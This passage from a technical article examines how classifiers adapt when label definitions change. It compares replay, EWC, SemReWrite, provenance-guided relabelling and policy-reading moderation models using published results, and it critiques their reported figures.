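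The false labels leave the buffer slowly. Reservoir sampling, the usual way to fill the buffer, keeps it a uniform random sample of everything seen so far. If the shop had seen 10,000 reviews before the change and has seen another 10,000 since, half of the three-star reviews in the buffer still have the old label. The best probability for a three-star review is then 0.25. That probability puts the review in the right class, but averaging the probabilities to estimate prevalence gives 0.45 instead of 0.40.

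Other methods penalise changes to important weights. The best known, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises

$$L_{new}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{old})^2$$

where $F_i$ measures how strongly the old predictions depend on weight i. To see the effect, imagine a classifier with a single adjustable number, the cut point c, which training has set at 2.5 stars. Let the loss on the new labels be $\tfrac{k}{2}(c-3.5)^2$. The best compromise is

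$$c = \frac{3.5\,k + 2.5\,\lambda F}{k + \lambda F}$$

If λF equals k, the cut point is 3.0, right on the three-star reviews. A stronger penalty leaves them positive. F is large because the old rule depended on the cut point, so the penalty is strongest on the parameter that has to change. A related method, learning without forgetting (LwF), penalises changes in the network's predictions instead of its weights, so it also pulls three-star reviews towards "positive".

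Parameter isolation freezes the weights that the network learned for one task and adds new ones for the next. The old weights will therefore always classify three-star reviews as positive. The new weights can learn the new threshold, but the texts look the same as before and don't indicate which weights to use, so someone has to tell the system which definition applies.

The standard tests of these remedies would not reveal the problem. According to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026), the usual scenarios contain only virtual drift, in which new kinds of input arrive but the old labels stay correct. In the class-by-class version, a class that has disappeared never comes back. The guide also says that selective forgetting is difficult in deep networks because their internal representations of different concepts are usually entangled.

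### Replay when labels switch

Korycki and Krawczyk (2021) ran a more relevant test in *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift*, simulating a person whose tastes change. Each class of image, such as cats or ships, is labelled either liked or disliked, and the learner receives only that label. The classes arrive one at a time. Every few batches, two earlier classes return with their labels switched, so the images stay the same but the labelling function changes. Each of the five image collections provided 30 batches, ten of them with switched labels.

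The table shows results averaged over the five collections. Each figure is a method's accuracy as a share of the accuracy of a network retrained offline after every batch.

| Method | Labels never switch | Labels switch |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without replay | 54% | 56% |
| Replay, keeping the oldest examples | 93% | 59% |
| Replay, keeping the newest examples | 91% | 79% |
| Replay, spreading examples over clusters | 97% | 71% |
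| Reactive subspace buffer | 98% | 96% |

Replay that keeps the oldest examples prevents most forgetting when the labels never switch, but is hardly better than no replay when they do. Keeping the newest examples removes false labels sooner but also loses examples of older classes. Cluster-based replay kept more varied examples, but in one test it never recovered its accuracy on a class after the first switch, because the old clusters kept their labels.

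The last method in the table, which Korycki and Krawczyk designed, corrects those labels. For each cluster of stored examples, it keeps a window of up to 100 recent examples that fell nearby. If a different label has become dominant there, the cluster takes that label and updates its contents from the window. If the two most common labels are nearly balanced, the cluster splits. The method also replays uncertain clusters less often. With $c_1$ and $c_2$ as the counts of the two most common labels, it draws an example from a cluster with probability

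$$\tanh\left(4\,\frac{c_1 - c_2}{c_1 + c_2}\right)$$

This is almost 1 when all the labels agree, 0.66 when they divide 60 to 40, and 0 when they are evenly divided.

The result is impressive, but the design suits the method. All the images of a class switch together, and images of one class tend to form clusters. Three-star reviews may not form a cluster, because many of them read like two-star or four-star reviews. The paper also reports 100% accuracy for the retrained network on four of the five collections, which is surprisingly high for held-out images. Every image arrived with its correct current label, so the experiment does not show how the method would perform with only a few labels.

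### Replacing outdated examples

A buffer can also be out of date even when its labels are correct. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) studied classes whose appearance changes. When a class returns, their method compares how uncertain a pretrained network is about the stored images and about the new ones. If the difference is large enough, it replaces all the stored images of that class with new labelled ones.

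In the main experiments, they rearranged the pixels of images from earlier classes and left the labels alone. They compared their method with no adaptation and with full relearning, which retrains on a complete labelled set of the changed images. These are the final accuracies for basic replay, with a buffer of 5,000 images except in the last row, where it holds 1,000:

| Data | No drift | Drift, no adaptation | Full relearning | Realigned memory |
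|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 drifts | 80.6% | 58.8% | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 drifts | 66.2% | 36.1% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 4 drifts | 22.9% | 11.0% | 22.1% | 24.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4 drifts | 9.9% | 7.1% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| CLEAR-10, photographs from 2004 to 2014 | 45.0% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.5% |

Realigning the memory worked about as well as full relearning in most of these tests, but some of the gain probably has nothing to do with drift. On Fashion-MNIST, the realigned model did 12 points better than a model that never faced drift, presumably because it had another chance to learn the returning classes. The natural changes in CLEAR-10 lowered performance by less than a point, so repairing that damage cannot account for most of the seven-point gain there. The original detector also missed about half of those natural changes, and the researchers had to replace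 it with one that compares image features.

Drift reduced accuracy more when the buffer was larger. On CIFAR-10, two drifts reduced the accuracy of basic replay by 5 points with 500 stored images and by 30 points with 5,000, although the larger buffer still gave higher final accuracy. A buffer can also be too small for realignment to help. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one replay method with 500 stored images reached 4.7% accuracy with realignment and 6.9% without it.

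Ashrafee and colleagues report that realignment reduces the need for labels by orders of magnitude. The reduction depends on the buffer's size, because each replaced image needs one new label. After four CIFAR-10 classes have changed, relearning them from their full training sets takes 20,000 labels, while realignment takes at most 500 with the smaller buffer and at most 5,000 with the larger one. The reduction could therefore be as small as a factor of four. The detector also needs labels, because it compares images class by class.

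The same procedure could remove false labels after a definition changes, but it would be wasteful. In a buffer of 500 reviews, balanced across star ratings, 300 have the label "positive" under the old threshold. Deleting all 300 would remove 100 false labels and 200 correct ones, and refilling the buffer would take 300 new labels. A shop that recorded the star ratings could instead relabel the 100 three-star reviews.

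### Rewriting only what a revision affects

Lamaakal and colleagues address revised definitions directly in a preprint from August 2026. Their method, SemReWrite, takes the old and new class descriptions, a few images labelled under the new ones, and a pool of unlabelled images. It uses CLIP, a pretrained model that converts images and texts into vectors in the same space. CLIP can classify an image by finding the description whose vector is most similar to the image's.

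Suppose a revision divides the class "vehicle" into "car" and "truck". SemReWrite computes each image's class probabilities with the old and new descriptions, then measures the difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is 1 for a clear picture of a truck, because all the probability moves to a new class, and 0 for a clear picture of a dog. Real probabilities are less clear-cut, and a new description can shift them even for images whose label should stay the same. A small network therefore learns from the new labels to estimate whether the revision affects an image.

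The average of these two numbers, a(x), controls how much the image's vector h(x) changes:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = h(x) + a(x)\,U V^{\top} h(x)$$

The method then rescales the result to length one. CLIP stays frozen. U and V have eight columns each, so for vectors of length 512 they contain 8,192 trainable numbers. The training objective rewards correct predictions on the new labels and agreement with the old model about unchanged classes, with more weight on images that seem unaffected. It also penalises any probability left on an old label that conflicts with the new one.

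To test the method, Lamaakal and colleagues built EvoShift-Bench from four image collections. They wrote the revisions themselves, by changing the rule that converts fixed annotations into labels. For example, a bird might at first belong to class A if it has a red wing, and later if it has a red wing or a striped breast. Rewrite accuracy is the accuracy on images whose correct label has changed, and preservation accuracy is the accuracy on the others. Obsolete retention measures how much the model still makes the old, now incorrect decisions. These are the results with four new labels per changed concept:

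| Method | Rewrite accuracy | Preservation accuracy | Obsolete retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 51.6% | 94.2% | 41.8% |
| New descriptions only | 65.8% | 92.5% | 29.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.7% | 80.1% | 13.6% |
| LoRA, a small trainable correction to frozen weights | 83.6% | 84.9% | 14.8% |
| EWC | 73.8% | 92.4% | 27.1% |
| LwF | 76.2% | 92.1% | 24.6% |
| Replay | 78.4% | 91.0% | 21.9% |
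| SemReWrite | 88.9% | 93.4% | 7.9% |

The continual-learning methods preserve valid knowledge well but also keep more obsolete decisions than fine-tuning, as the star example would suggest. Replay had an unusual advantage because its buffer held only examples whose labels were still valid. It would probably have done worse with false labels in the buffer. A weaker penalty would presumably move EWC closer to fine-tuning, so its position in the table partly depends on the penalty strength used.

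The benefit of further labels depends on the method. Each cell gives rewrite accuracy, then preservation accuracy:

| Method | 1 label per concept | 4 labels | 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New descriptions only | 65.8% / 92.5% | 65.8% / 92.5% | 65.8% / 92.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.2% / 84.8% | 84.7% / 80.1% | 90.1% / 74.2% |
| LoRA | 72.0% / 89.0% | 83.6% / 84.9% | 88.2% / 82.8% |
| SemReWrite | 79.2% / 94.0% | 88.9% / 93.4% | 92.6% / 92.8% |

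With full fine-tuning, more labels improve accuracy on the changed concepts but reduce it on the unchanged ones. SemReWrite largely avoids this trade-off, apparently because it both preserves old predictions and penalises old labels. Removing the term that preserves old predictions lowered preservation accuracy from 93.4% to 79.0%, and removing the penalty on old labels raised obsolete retention from 7.9% to 18.9%. Making the new description deliberately ambiguous lowered rewrite accuracy to 77.6%.

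Some of the preprint's figures are hard to reconcile. An affected image is one whose old label is now wrong, so a good old model should get nearly all of these images wrong. The preprint's old model gets 51.6% of them right, and the preprint does not explain why. The preprint also proves that overall accuracy is a weighted average of rewrite and preservation accuracy, so it should lie between them. Yet in a test with five successive revisions, overall accuracy is below both every time. After the first revision, it is 88.7%, while the other two are 89.2% and 93.5%. The measures may come from different sets of images, but the preprint does not say so.

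No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The constructed revisions are also tidier than many real ones, since every image has a definite new label that can be determined from the annotations. Lamaakal and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot learn distinctions that are not visible in the image, such as whether a vehicle has a commercial registration. They also expect its advantage to shrink when a revision affects almost everything.

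### When an old definition returns

A shop might raise its threshold for a holiday promotion and lower it again in January. The old classifier then becomes right again, and a model that adapted less to the revision has an advantage. Lamaakal and colleagues tested this by switching from one definition to another and back. Full fine-tuning was 87.9% accurate under the original definition the first time and 75.5% when that definition returned. LwF lost only 2.9 points, replay 2.8 and SemReWrite 1.2.

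The comparison leaves out the simple alternative of saving a copy of the old model. If exactly the same definition returns and the inputs have not changed, the copy is as accurate as before. The shop still has to know which copy to use, but one new label for a three-star review can be enough to show this. A saved copy is less useful if the shop has since started selling new products, because it lacks what the newer model has learned about them.

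Some of the old knowledge may remain in the network even without a saved copy. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could still recover detailed concepts from a network's internal features after the network was trained on later tasks. Forgetting was often partial, and EWC and LwF left more of this information recoverable than plain training did. The remaining information could make it easier to relearn an old definition if it returns. Correct new predictions therefore do not prove that the old associations are gone.

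### Whether continual learning solves concept shift

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, presents continual learning as the appropriate response to concept drift, and González and colleagues suggest it as a model for the later phase of learning. But continual learning needs a source of new information, and the experiments support only the narrower claim that, once a model has that information, how it absorbs it matters a great deal. Korycki and Krawczyk gave their learners the correct label of every image, and with the same stream of labels one method reached 56% of the retrained network's accuracy and another reached 96%.

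A classifier that learns only from its own predictions, as in gradual self-training, keeps the old threshold. Neither replay nor a penalty on changes can correct that threshold, so the shop has to provide new labels or a written definition.

With that information, continual learning may not be necessary, because a shop that kept the star ratings can retrain from scratch on relabelled reviews, which avoids catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is useful when retraining from scratch is impossible or too expensive, for example because the shop had to delete old records or because its classifier uses a pretrained model whose training data it does not have.

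One proposal for reducing computation is machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples from a model without full retraining. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) uses it to imitate a model trained only on recent data, and argues that under certain assumptions the predictions come close to those of a retrained model, with much less computation. Choosing what to remove by age is crude, however, because after the threshold rises it would discard old five-star reviews, whose labels are still right, along with the three-star ones.

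Old labels can remain useful even when they no longer determine the class. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (2022) studies classes that are split into finer ones over time, and compares relabelling the old data with labelling new data. Labelling new data worked better in its experiments, because the learner then had more labelled examples in total. An old label such as "vehicle" does not distinguish cars from trucks, but it still rules out "dog". Old labels are less useful for the star ratings. When the threshold rises, every old "negative" label remains correct, but an example labelled "positive" could now belong to either class.

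## Giving the model a written definition instead of labels

When people change a labelling rule on purpose, they can usually write the new one down. The proof that unlabelled data cannot distinguish two possible rules does not apply to a system that also receives this text, because each rule would be described differently. For example, a shop that announces that "positive" now means at least four stars supplies the information missing from its unlabelled reviews.

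If a label can be computed from recorded fields, such as a star rating or a blood pressure reading, a program can apply the new definition to stored records and produce new labels. If the label requires judgement, as "harassment" does, a language model can classify each item with the definition in its prompt.

### Running the new rule on old records

Relabelling reviews by their star ratings takes almost no computation. Other rules take much more because they combine several databases or follow chains of links between accounts. An organisation with such a rule, even an exact one, may still need a classifier because some of the information may be missing or too slow to fetch when a prediction is due. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, proposes a way to avoid rerunning the whole rule on every record.

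The method first lists the differences between the old and new rules, which are written as conditions joined by AND, OR and NOT. It then checks each record's provenance, the stored information about the conditions that determined its old label. Suppose a hospital counts patients as having high blood pressure if their reading is above a threshold or they take medication for it, and the threshold falls from 140/90 to 130/80. A patient with a reading of 120/75 is below both thresholds, so their label stays the same. A patient on medication keeps the label whatever the reading, because one true condition makes an OR true. (Likewise, one false condition makes an AND false.) Only patients between the thresholds who take no medication can change label.

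Lamaakal proves that a record keeps its label if unchanged conditions of this kind block every path from the revised part of the rule to the result. The program skips those records and runs the new rule on the rest. It then updates the classifier on the records whose labels changed and on a sample of unaffected ones, to preserve what is still correct. If the provenance is complete and a program can execute the rule, this method finds the same changed labels as rerunning the rule on every record.

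The tests used simulated mobile payments, census records, network traffic and citations between research papers. Lamaakal wrote the revisions, which included lowering a threshold from the 75th to the 60th percentile and adding or removing a condition. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Method | Accuracy | Records reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, no update | 82.7% | 0% | 0 s |
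| Replay | 89.2% | 17.5% | 325 s |
| Update on randomly chosen records | 88.8% | 14.7% | 210 s |
| Provenance-guided update | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabelling everything and retraining | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |

The provenance-guided update took 82% less time than full relabelling and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. Neither method needed human labels, so the update saves only computation, and many organisations would accept the extra 14 minutes that full relabelling takes after each revision. The update is more attractive when the rule takes a lot of computation to run and the revision is narrow. In a separate test, it was more than eight times as fast as full relabelling when the revision affected 5% of records, but often less than twice as fast when it affected 70%.

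Some of the figures reported in the preprint are puzzling. The method found 94.6% of the affected records, although the theorem guarantees all of them. Lamaakal notes that approximate provenance can void the guarantee. But the figure rose to 98.4% without the step that certifies records as unaffected, so that step apparently cleared some records whose labels had changed. A random 14.7% of records also included 71.1% of the affected ones. This is harder to explain, because a random sample of that size should include about 14.7% of them, unless the measure counts something else.

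A program can't execute every revision. For cases that needed human judgement, Lamaakal compared ways of choosing which records people should label. With 32 labels, choosing uncertain records from those the revision might affect gave an average F1 score of 89.2%, compared with 83.5% for choosing at random.

### Classifiers that take a policy as input

Content moderators often revise rules that no program can execute. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight language models for applying such rules. The user supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it returns a label. Developers can therefore change the policy without retraining the model (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*).

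*CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces a policy for the smaller of the two models. For medical advice, label 1 (a violation) covers diagnosing a condition without stating uncertainty or recommending a professional, and label 0 covers general or educational information. A moderator edits these descriptions to permit something that used to be a violation.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which each model applied several policies to the same text. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy:

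| Model | Right under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal policy-reading model | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before training on policies | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before training on policies | 32.1% |

Training a model to read policies clearly helped, by 14 points for the larger model and 12 for the smaller one. The absolute figures are low partly because the scoring is strict. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time under each would be right under all five only 47% of the time. The report does not give the number of policies or say whether any also appeared in training, so these results are weak evidence about how the models handle a new policy. The extra training helped much less on two public moderation datasets, by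 2 to 4 points of F1.

OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform policy-reading models, although it gives no figures. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends policy-reading models for subtle subjects, for risks with too few labelled examples, and for uses where quality matters more than speed. Just after a revision, hardly any examples may be labelled under the new rule, so a policy-reading model has an advantage that it may lose as new labels accumulate.

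These models are also slow and expensive to run on everything that people post. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content its Safety Reasoner examines. If those classifiers were trained on labels made under the old policy, they may miss newly prohibited posts, which then never reach the model that has the new policy.

*RePolicy* (2026) applies the same approach to AI agents, programs that carry out sequences of actions. Its model selects from a library of 30 policies with 358 clauses and checks a record of the agent's actions against them. The paper warns that the decisions depend on the coverage and correctness of the policies. It recommends keeping the policies current and using the model alongside access controls, logging and human oversight.

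### Policies that the models have not seen

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, test new policies more directly. Their benchmark contains 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies. The first policy is a list of independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so that one rule can change the effect of another. The third expresses a similar structure in invented concepts, which a model can understand only from the definitions in the prompt. The model has to list every rule that the conversation violates. The table shows how often its list was exactly right:

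| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The policies also get longer, from an average of 16 rules to 29 and then 33, which lowers the chance of a perfect list even if each rule is no harder. If errors are independent, GPT-5.5's 54.0% at the first level corresponds to about 96% accuracy per rule. At that accuracy, it would get 33% of lists right with 29 rules and 28% with 33. Length alone could explain its whole decline at the second level, but only part of the decline at the third. A measure that depends less on length also worsens more at the third level than at the second. Of the rules that appeared in GPT-5.5's list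 or the correct one, 10% appeared in only one of them at the first level, 15% at the second and 31% at the third.

Combining many rules seems to be the main difficulty for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. Its score with exceptions and conditions rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied only the relevant context. Someone with a long policy could do the same, though it requires many more calls to the model.

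Models made some errors by matching words without checking what the speaker meant. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes treated a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied as a claim the chatbot endorsed. When a definition included an exception, models often applied it because a single phrase seemed to trigger it, and missed other details that ruled it out.

Some of the measured error may come from the benchmark itself. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the correct labels, and human experts agreed with slightly over 90% of the results in the samples they reviewed. Most real revisions use familiar words, which makes them easier to understand but creates another problem.

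### Words that keep their usual meaning

A language model has learned what "positive" or "toxic" usually means before it reads a definition. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested how firmly models keep these meanings by putting examples with reversed labels in the prompt, such as favourable reviews marked "negative". The test questions kept their normal answers, so a model that followed the examples would score well below 50%. Small models' scores fell only slightly, while some larger models' scores fell far below 50%. GPT-3 models' scores fell only to the level of guessing, even when every example had the wrong label.

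*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that models trained to follow instructions could not follow reversed labels either, so size was not the only factor. Its remedy was to train the models further on examples labelled with arbitrary symbols, so that they had to learn the rule from the examples. According to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), even hundreds of examples with reversed labels in the prompt have often failed to change the behaviour of smaller models.

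Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a similar test with written definitions. They took three sets of categories that political scientists use and moved each definition to a different category name, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". These are the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 texts per dataset with ten different rearrangements:

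| Texts | Follows the new definition | Keeps the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

With eight protest categories, random guessing would match the new definition about 12% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, followed the new definitions for about a quarter of the texts in the first two datasets and for none in the third, on a smaller sample.

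Training the models on the original labels made them less suited to a change in definitions. It increased agreement with the original labels by 5 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset, but barely changed how often the models followed the new definitions. An organisation that measured accuracy before the revision would see only the improvement.

Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the rearranged definitions together with the training examples most similar to each text. When the examples kept their old labels, the model's F1 score under the new definitions was about 0.02. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 when the researchers relabelled the examples to match the new definitions. Anyone who revises a definition should also relabel the examples in the prompt, which a program can do if the new rule is executable.

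These experiments swap the names of categories, but most revisions move the boundary between categories. When a shop raises its threshold for a "positive" review from three stars to four, enthusiastic reviews stay positive and only three-star reviews change label. The low scores in the table therefore don't show how often a model would misclassify those three-star reviews.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, come closer to testing a moved boundary. They tested nine language models on datasets that define toxic content differently. For example, one definition may cover only attacks on people's identity, while another covers any disruptive behaviour in a game. The models first classified texts with only the name of the task. Adding definitions, examples or automatically optimised prompts corrected only 34.8% of the resulting errors, and errors made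 with high confidence were especially likely to remain. The human labels in such datasets are open to dispute, so some of the answers still counted as errors may be reasonable.

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from the wrong dataset. This shifted the predictions, so the models used the definitions to some extent, but their stated confidence did not fall. A moderator who accidentally leaves last year's policy in the prompt therefore can't rely on a drop in confidence to notice the mistake.

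They suggest a quick check before choosing a model, which is to have it explain the concept in its own words and measure how similar the explanation is to the intended definition. Across 54 pairings of models and datasets, similarity had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy after allowing for differences between datasets. This makes the check useful for comparing models, although it leaves over 80% of the variation unexplained.

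*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reported results more favourable to written definitions. Models generally gave an explicit definition priority over what they had learned before, and GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer when definitions conflicted. Mishra and Casanova and their colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard or other models trained specifically to apply policies, which may follow a redefined label more reliably.

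### When the text is not enough

A definition can leave the boundary vague even if a model follows it perfectly. The policy on medical advice requires a statement of uncertainty, but it doesn't specify whether "this usually works" qualifies. Two careful moderators could disagree, so somebody has to decide such cases and record the decisions, which are labels. A few such labels can help a lot, as they did in the SemReWrite experiments.

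Labelled cases are also needed to check whether the model applies the definition as intended. Asking the model the same question repeatedly and looking for disagreement is a poor substitute. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) examined errors that models make when they lack the local meaning of a term. For 154 of 229 wrong answers, ten further attempts all agreed with one another, so this check would have missed two thirds of the errors.

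A better check is to run the model with the old definition and then with the new one, and have people label some of the items on which its answers differ, plus a random sample of the rest. A model that keeps applying the old meaning gives the same answer under both definitions, so the resulting mistakes are among the items whose answers don't change. If such mistakes are common, even a small random sample will probably include one.

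A written definition doesn't help when the world changes and the definition stays the same, as with lending after an economic crisis. The lender's definition of "default" specifies what counts as one, but a language model can't use it to predict which of this year's applicants will stop paying.
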